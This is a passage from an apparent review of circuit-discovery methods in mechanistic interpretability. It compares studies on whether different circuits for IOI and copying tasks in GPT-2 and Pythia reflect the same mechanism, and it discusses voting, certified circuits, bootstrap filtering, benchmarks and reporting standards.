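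The last row fits an existing result that edge pruning gave more consistent, though larger, circuits when they had to match the whole vocabulary. Testing on new prompts would be more informative. The counting argument gives no reason for two sums to agree on prompts outside the original set, so circuits that match only by coincidence should start to disagree there, while real alternative pathways should keep working.

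## Are the different circuits different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits with different edges do the same computation in Pythia models. Mahale concludes that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable, because they don't get the same prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion has better support, but only for circuits that share a large core. Mahale's conclusion depends on a statistic that can be near zero even when two circuits share a mechanism.

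### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used prompts with five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The copying rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could change them without changing the task.

They grouped words by frequency in the Pythia models' training text. Four bands, from low to very high, each covered about a 3.5-fold range, and a fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each of three word samples in each of the five conditions and five models.

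| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Accuracy of edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

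Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But resampling words within a band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands does. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. These circuits still worked about equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original.

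The edges that all five conditions share don't match the full circuit's accuracy on their own, especially in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Each band has its own version of this majority core, the set of edges found in at least three conditions. In the largest model, the versions from two bands have an overlap of 0.656 on average, so they share about four-fifths of their edges.

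The shared edges are also consistent with a copying mechanism. In one known mechanism, previous token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use this to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word after it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this induction pattern are in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions.

### How well do the circuits transfer?

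The averages in the table obscure one failure in the largest model. Circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words, about 11 percentage points below the roughly 83% that circuits from the two lower-frequency bands averaged on those words. The lower-frequency circuits, by contrast, scored 92.1% on common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this one-way failure to circuit size, since the lower-frequency circuits are about a fifth larger in that model and contain most of the other circuits' edges. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require two mechanisms. ACDC may prune more edges when the words are easy, and some of those edges may matter for harder words.

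The paper also reports a narrower test, which adds a band's own edges to the strict core and measures the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. In the smallest model, the ratio was 81%. The paper describes the added edges as those that only one condition's circuit contains, but in all five models the same-band gain matches the whole accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit to three decimal places. The test therefore probably added every edge of the full circuit outside the core, which would make it another comparison of whole circuits rather than a test of the edges unique to one band.

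A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remains on the circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it comes from resample ablation, because it disappears with zero ablation and is no longer statistically significant with mean ablation. Neither result is convincing in the three larger models. Zero ablation lowers their accuracy below 1%, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage grows to between 0.048 and 0.069, although the estimates are noisier. Some weak specialisation for word frequency is therefore still possible.

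### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the full models' representations of rare and common words are interchangeable. They took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps across bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

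This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers report the swap at the layer where it worked best. In the 70M, 160M and 410M models, that was the last layer. The prediction depends only on the residual stream leaving the last layer at that position, so replacing it has to produce the first prompt's prediction, however the model computed it. In the two largest models, two more layers followed the swap. This shows that those two layers can use states from any band, but gives little evidence about how the earlier layers found the answer.

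### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference means little if the tests would miss a real one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the models learned both rules.

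Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of each model. In one model, ablating the attention heads after the first layer cut copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 and left memorised answers intact. Ablating the MLPs in the same layers cut accuracy on memorised answers to 0.20 and left copying accuracy at 0.99. Six of the seven models passed this check.

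In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes, and accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 when the researchers tested them on the other rule. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. It might not detect two ways of copying that use many of the same heads. The researchers also excluded the one model whose routes weren't cleanly separate.

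The main result also held on a second task, in which the model had to choose "are" over "is" after prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". The researchers varied how common the nouns were. Across three frequency bands with matched word lengths, circuits were at most 0.019 more accurate on their own band than on the others, and only the 410M model had a statistically reliable advantage. Edges shared by at least three of five conditions recovered between 99.6% and 103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy on average. The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits no longer transferred more easily from rarer to more common nouns than in the other direction. This supports the view that circuit size caused the one-way failure in the copying task.

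### Agreement beyond chance

Another objection, from Mahale, is that two circuits could have the same average accuracy but succeed on different prompts. When Mahale compared pairs of IOI circuits on each prompt, the two circuits were both right or both wrong 60.3% of the time.

Some of this agreement happens by chance. Suppose two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of prompts and both wrong on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

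$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With 100 prompts and ten mistakes per circuit, kappa depends on how many mistakes the circuits have in common:

| Prompts both circuits get wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Mahale's kappa was 0.015, which implies that about 59.7% agreement would be expected by chance. The observed agreement was barely higher, at 60.3%. Mahale uses this result to answer Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts.

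Differences in accuracy explain part of the low kappa. If one circuit is right on 51% of prompts and another on 95%, they can agree on at most 56%, and they would agree on 50.9% by chance. Kappa then can't exceed 0.10, even if the weaker circuit succeeds only where the stronger one does. But Mahale also compared circuits of the same size, which tend to have more similar accuracy, and kappa was still between 0.016 and 0.047.

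### The same check on the Pythia circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of individual examples, and they cite this as support for their conclusion. The circuits' average accuracies imply nearly the same range by chance:

| Pythia model | Average circuit accuracy | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 92.2% | 85.6% |
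| 410M | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| 1.4B | 87.9% | 78.7% |

The raw agreement is therefore not evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. In the corrected figures in the paper's appendix, kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. By Mahale's standard, most of the Pythia circuits would not be interchangeable either.

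Oddly, circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands, probably because of how the researchers paired the examples. Two circuits from the same band come from different samples of words, and each sample has its own test prompts. If the comparison matched prompts by their position in each test set, the results would be unrelated and kappa would be about zero, however similar the circuits were. Circuits from different bands can come from the same sample, so some of those pairs may have used the same prompts. The appendix doesn't specify the pairing.

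Mahale's comparison may have the same problem. The random seed selects the prompts, and the paper doesn't state that both circuits in a pair were scored on the same ones. With five seeds and two prompt variants, about a fifth of pairs share a seed and about a tenth share both seed and variant. If kappa is about zero for the other pairs, the overall value of 0.015 implies roughly 0.07 to 0.15 for pairs with matching prompts. For circuits of the same size, the range would be about 0.08 to 0.47. Recalculating kappa for only the pairs with identical prompts would show whether the comparison has this problem, without any new circuit discovery.

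Even a properly measured low kappa wouldn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism but be missing different weak edges, so that each fails on its own random 10% of prompts and their kappa is zero. Conversely, two different algorithms could fail on the same confusing prompts and have a high kappa. If both circuits are right every time, as in the low-overlap IOI pair from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kappa is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

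### Can both studies be right?

The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be correct. Transfer measures whether a circuit still does the task when the prompts change, while kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes. The Pythia circuits did well on transfer but poorly on kappa.

The tasks also differ. Circuits have more ways to diverge on IOI in GPT-2, which has backup heads, heads that work against the answer, and different circuits for the two name orders. Copying in Pythia looks simpler. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved the target to before the five repeated words, Pythia-160M never gave the right answer and in 94.2% of cases predicted the word after them instead. They conclude that the model has a single copying mechanism, but the test shows only that the model follows one rule, which several routes through the model could carry out.

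The circuits also differed in quality. Every Pythia circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, whereas Mahale's smallest circuits did no better than guessing. Comparing circuits that can't do the task can't show whether their mechanisms match. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because kappa was also low for Mahale's most accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each 95% accurate should agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and the highest agreement at any size was 92%.

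Finally, the studies differ in what they varied. In their main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words and kept the metric, the replacement value and each model's threshold fixed. Mahale varied settings such as the metric and the replacement value, so some pairs of circuits explain different things and may legitimately differ.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their experiment with EAP-IG, whose circuits overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60. They again found that circuits had no consistent advantage on their own word-frequency band, and the largest advantage was 4.6 percentage points. This supports the claim that word frequency doesn't create separate mechanisms, but it doesn't establish that an EAP-IG circuit and an ACDC circuit have the same mechanism, because they compared bands within each method.

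The Pythia result also can't establish whether the low-overlap IOI circuits are different mechanisms. Even in the largest Pythia model, two circuits from different bands share about half their edges, and those shared edges account for most of what the circuits do, whereas the two IOI circuits share less than a tenth of their edges.

### What would make two mechanisms the same?

Whether two circuits have the same mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. In the two-copy model, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ both copy the input but use different nodes, so they have the same mechanism if the description covers only the algorithm, and different mechanisms if it also specifies the nodes.

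*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models and across model sizes, and also found that the algorithm often stayed the same while individual components changed. Conversely, Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit can support several interpretations, so identical edges don't guarantee a unique algorithm.

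Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formally define when two interpretations are equivalent. An interpretation is a high-level account of a model's computation, and an implementation is any model that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. The definition depends on a chosen level of abstraction, because Sun and Toneva found that omitting the level led to pathological results.

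Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by altering components outside its circuit. This should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's internal activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
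4. Repeat with new variants. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of trials in which the first and second models are closer to their own variants, the score is $1 - |a + b - 1|$.

If both models are always closer to their own variants, $a + b = 2$ and the score is 0. If the other model is just as likely to be closer, both shares are 0.5 and the score is 1. But the score is also 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which can happen when one model's variants are all similar and the other's vary widely. Reporting the two shares separately would distinguish these cases.

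Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformer versions of each. Versions of the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so the score can distinguish algorithms that accuracy can't.

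On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work that found different IOI circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only speculate about why.

These experiments compare different models, not two circuits in one model. A researcher could treat each circuit as a separate model by ablating everything else, but the two would still share embeddings and many components, which alone might make their activations look alike. Testing the score on pairs of circuits with known differences, such as those for the copying and memorised rules, would show whether it still works for circuits within one model.

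### Tests that would show a real difference

The strongest evidence that two circuits are different mechanisms would be selective damage in both directions, as in the two-rule transformers. If ablating one set of components disrupts behaviour X but not Y, and ablating another does the reverse, a single shared mechanism is hard to defend. Transfer between circuits of similar size and accuracy should also fail in both directions, because a one-way failure may only mean that one circuit is missing some edges.

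When two circuits are found on the same prompts, researchers can't test whether they transfer to a second condition. They have to find inputs or interventions for which the proposed algorithms predict different answers. For IOI, they could give each circuit internal signals from a sentence that repeats the same name but first mentions it in a different position. If one circuit's answer follows the name and the other's follows the position, the circuits use different information. Researchers should make such swaps in the middle layers, before the model has determined its answer.

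Comparing logit differences on individual prompts would be more informative than comparing right-or-wrong scores. Researchers could run both circuits on identical clean and corrupted prompts, subtract the part of each logit difference that the prompt's general difficulty explains, and correlate what remains. Repeated runs with the same settings would provide the baseline. If circuits from different settings match each other as closely as repeated runs do, their different edges are no evidence of different mechanisms. A much weaker match would suggest a real difference, which the swaps could then help identify.

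## How can unstable circuits be stabilised or reported?

Repeating a search and keeping only the parts that recur makes a circuit more stable, and sometimes more accurate. But this doesn't rule out other circuits that work as well, so researchers also need to report their settings and look for alternatives.

### Voting over repeated runs

The simplest way to stabilise a circuit is to take a majority vote across runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three samples of words and kept the edges that most runs selected. In the Pythia models they tested, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points and hardly changed how well the circuits transferred between rare and common words.

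If each run selects an edge independently with probability $p$, the edge survives a vote over three runs with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

An edge that appears in 90% of runs survives 97% of votes, while one that appears in 20% of runs survives 10%. Voting therefore makes the inclusion or exclusion of most edges more consistent, but an edge that appears in half the runs still survives half the votes.

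When parts are interchangeable, the vote can also discard all of them, even though the circuit needs one. Suppose a task needs any one of three equivalent heads and each run picks one at random. In 2/9 of cases, the three runs pick three different heads and the vote discards them all.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a stricter vote that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

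1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and run the search on what remains. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Estimate each component's inclusion probability, which is the share of runs that select it.
3. Keep the component if this probability is clearly above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if the probability of exclusion is clearly above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit leaves out the components on which the method abstains.

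According to their theorem, the decisions to keep or exclude components stay the same after up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

This holds with 99.9% confidence if the search doesn't depend on the order of the examples and every other setting stays fixed. For images, Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$. For IOI, they used $\tau = 0.90$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, which gives $r = 9$.

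The formula holds because the edits can't affect a run that deletes all the edited examples. A run does this with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, so the edits can lower a component's inclusion probability by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

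However, the proof shows only that the majority of runs can't switch from including a component to excluding it, which is less than the theorem states. With the image settings, replacing one image could lower a component's inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still select the component, but a new analysis would leave it out because its probability would be below the 0.95 threshold.

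High deletion rates can also leave small datasets empty. On Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99 to certify circuits against 50 or more edits. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. An edge can therefore reach an inclusion probability of 0.9 only if the search also selects it when the dataset is empty, or if the software replaces empty datasets. Replacing them would break the deletion rule that the proof assumes.

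In image classification, pairs of certified circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds and 100 ImageNet classes. But the seeds changed only which images each run deleted from the dataset, not the dataset itself. With 1,000 runs, an inclusion probability near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so only components very close to the threshold can change. The overlap shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the votes, but not that a new set of images would give the same circuit.

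Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, but measured the circuits' size and accuracy rather than their overlap. On IOI, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. This is a useful reduction, but the circuit still has about 4,200 edges.

The accuracy gains on images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the full model also doesn't describe that model faithfully.

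The method takes little extra compute when the search scores each example separately, because researchers can store the scores and reuse them. For an image classifier, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one. ACDC would need a new search for each run, because whether it removes an edge depends on the average effect over the prompts in that run.

### Bootstrap selection of edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use resampling to filter edges before building a circuit. When they computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of IOI prompts, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges with non-negligible scores changed sign, appearing helpful in some samples and harmful in others. Their filter calculates each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ over $\tau$ bootstrap samples, and keeps the edge if the interval

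$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely beyond a cut-off on the positive or negative side. Here $\tau$ is the number of samples, not a threshold.

This interval is about three times too narrow to measure uncertainty about the prompts, because it divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by $\sqrt{10}$. That standard deviation already estimates the standard error of the edge's mean score. For an edge with a mean of 0.010 and a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.010, the usual interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.030, so the sign is uncertain. The filter's interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016, so the edge passes a cut-off of zero. Adding bootstrap samples would narrow the filter's interval further without adding any new prompts.

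Nikankin and colleagues evaluated the filter with two scores from MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The performance score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The distance score is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

| Model, IOI task | Performance, no filter | Performance, filter | Distance, no filter | Distance, filter |
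|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The filter improves performance in all three models but makes the circuits match the model less closely in two of them. At a performance score near 3, the circuits already favour the right name much more strongly than the model does, so a higher score isn't necessarily a better explanation. Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure whether the filter made circuits overlap more, so its effect on stability is unknown.

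### Testing a circuit someone has already found

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict statistical tests for a given circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
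- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones with 90% of the model's edges.

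A circuit can fail the equivalence test over a tiny difference from the model. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much, so a circuit whose logit difference is 0.001 too low on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive either, because it only means the test found no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real ones.

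The independence test can reveal an alternative pathway, because if a second pathway survives the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance should still be related to the full model's. But none of the tests checks whether another search would find the same circuit. Shi and colleagues also kept each circuit's original experimental setup, so their main results don't show whether a circuit would pass with a different metric or replacement value.

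### What a shared benchmark can settle

The MIB benchmark makes circuit discovery methods much easier to compare by fixing the corrupted prompts, the metric and nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Researchers also submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data.

The benchmark has also encouraged methods that combine several searches. In Arad, Belinkov and colleagues' *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), one team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from mask learning. On IOI in GPT-2, the combination scored 2.43 on performance, against 1.85 for EAP-IG, and about the same on distance. Averaging makes the result depend less on one gradient estimate, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the circuits become more stable.

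Arad and colleagues describe the goal of this part of the competition as finding "a minimal set of model components", but there may be several such sets. In the two-copy model, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie for smallest, so two methods could share first place with no components in common. For the same reason, a method that switched between $A$ and $B$ at random would score as well as one that always returned $A$.

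MIB partly addresses this by testing methods on models whose circuits are known. Ordinary EAP with average activations scored 0.78 at recovering these circuits, compared with 0.71 for EAP-IG and 0.44 for a random ranking. But on IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG had a much better distance score, 0.03 against 0.29. The two results come from different models, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it suggests that the most faithful method isn't always the best at finding the right circuit.

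### Guidelines and audits

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared guidelines and a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms after a paper appears. One of their examples is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

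They suggest a standard for reporting interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a format that lets an auditor recompute the results. They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation against ten guidelines. A toy IOI explanation met eight of them but lacked results for different random seeds and for ties during pruning.

Catching those omissions is useful, but the tool only checks whether the text presents evidence and doesn't rerun the experiments. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their platform is still a proposal, and its usefulness would depend on researchers taking part.

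### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

A fixed rule can return the same circuit every time even when many circuits would work. In the two-copy model, ACDC with a fixed search order always keeps the same copy, say $B$, whatever the random seed, as long as the prompts include an input of 1. The overlap between runs is 1, but reversing the search order would return $\{A\}$, which works just as well. Certification wouldn't reveal this, because it varies the examples and not the search order.

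A stable method can also be consistently wrong, as EAP can be even with unlimited prompts. A program that printed the same 100 edges for every model would be perfectly stable, even though its output would not depend on the model.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. In their own bootstrap tests, only the one-edge agreement circuit in GPT-2 reached this level. Failing to reach it is a reasonable warning sign, but reaching it is not evidence that the circuit is unique.

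Researchers can learn more by varying the search order as well as the prompts, and recording which components appear together. In the two-copy model, $A$ and $B$ would each appear in about half the runs but never in the same one. A strict vote would discard both and leave a circuit that doesn't work. Reporting "either $A$ or $B$" would show that the circuit needs one of them.

### A checklist for one IOI circuit

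Suppose a researcher uses ACDC to study how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John". The table below lists one reasonable set of settings, with a reason to report each one. The researcher should also publish the code and the full list of edges, with the share of runs in which ACDC selected each edge. If the full set of runs would take too much compute, the researcher should state which runs are missing.

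| Choice | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", not why it outputs a name at all | A head that promotes all names helps to answer only the second question |
| Metric | KL divergence, plus a second search with logit difference | ACDC's agreement with the hand-made circuit was 0.869 with KL and 0.589 with logit difference |
| Clean prompts | 500 ABBA and 500 BABA prompts, with separate scores | One GPT-2 circuit found on ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of 0.87 on ABBA and 0.54 on BABA |
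| Corrupted prompts | Three new names, with examples | Two other corruptions revealed nine heads in total, but only three in common |
| Replacement value | Activations from the corrupted prompts, plus a retest with averages | ACDC circuits averaged 353 edges with corrupted activations and 2,195 with zeros |
| What to cut | Single edges in both the search and the test, with one decision for all token positions | Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised accuracy by up to 0.85 in Pythia |
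| Size | The threshold and number of edges, plus results one step above and below | Between one step above and one step below the chosen threshold, the number of edges changed by a factor of about 2 to 3 in Pythia |
| Search order | Ten random orders of the heads within each layer | The order determined about half the edges in an average IOI circuit |
| Prompt sample | The mean and spread of overlap across 100 bootstrap samples | EAP-IG circuits for IOI in GPT-2 had a mean overlap of only 0.67 |
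| Alternatives | A search that penalises edges from the first circuit, with both circuits' accuracy and KL divergence | This kind of search found two IOI circuits with 100% accuracy and an overlap of 0.041 |
| Controls | The same measurements for random circuits of equal size | Random circuits with 10,000 edges all gave the same description of where the circuit lies |
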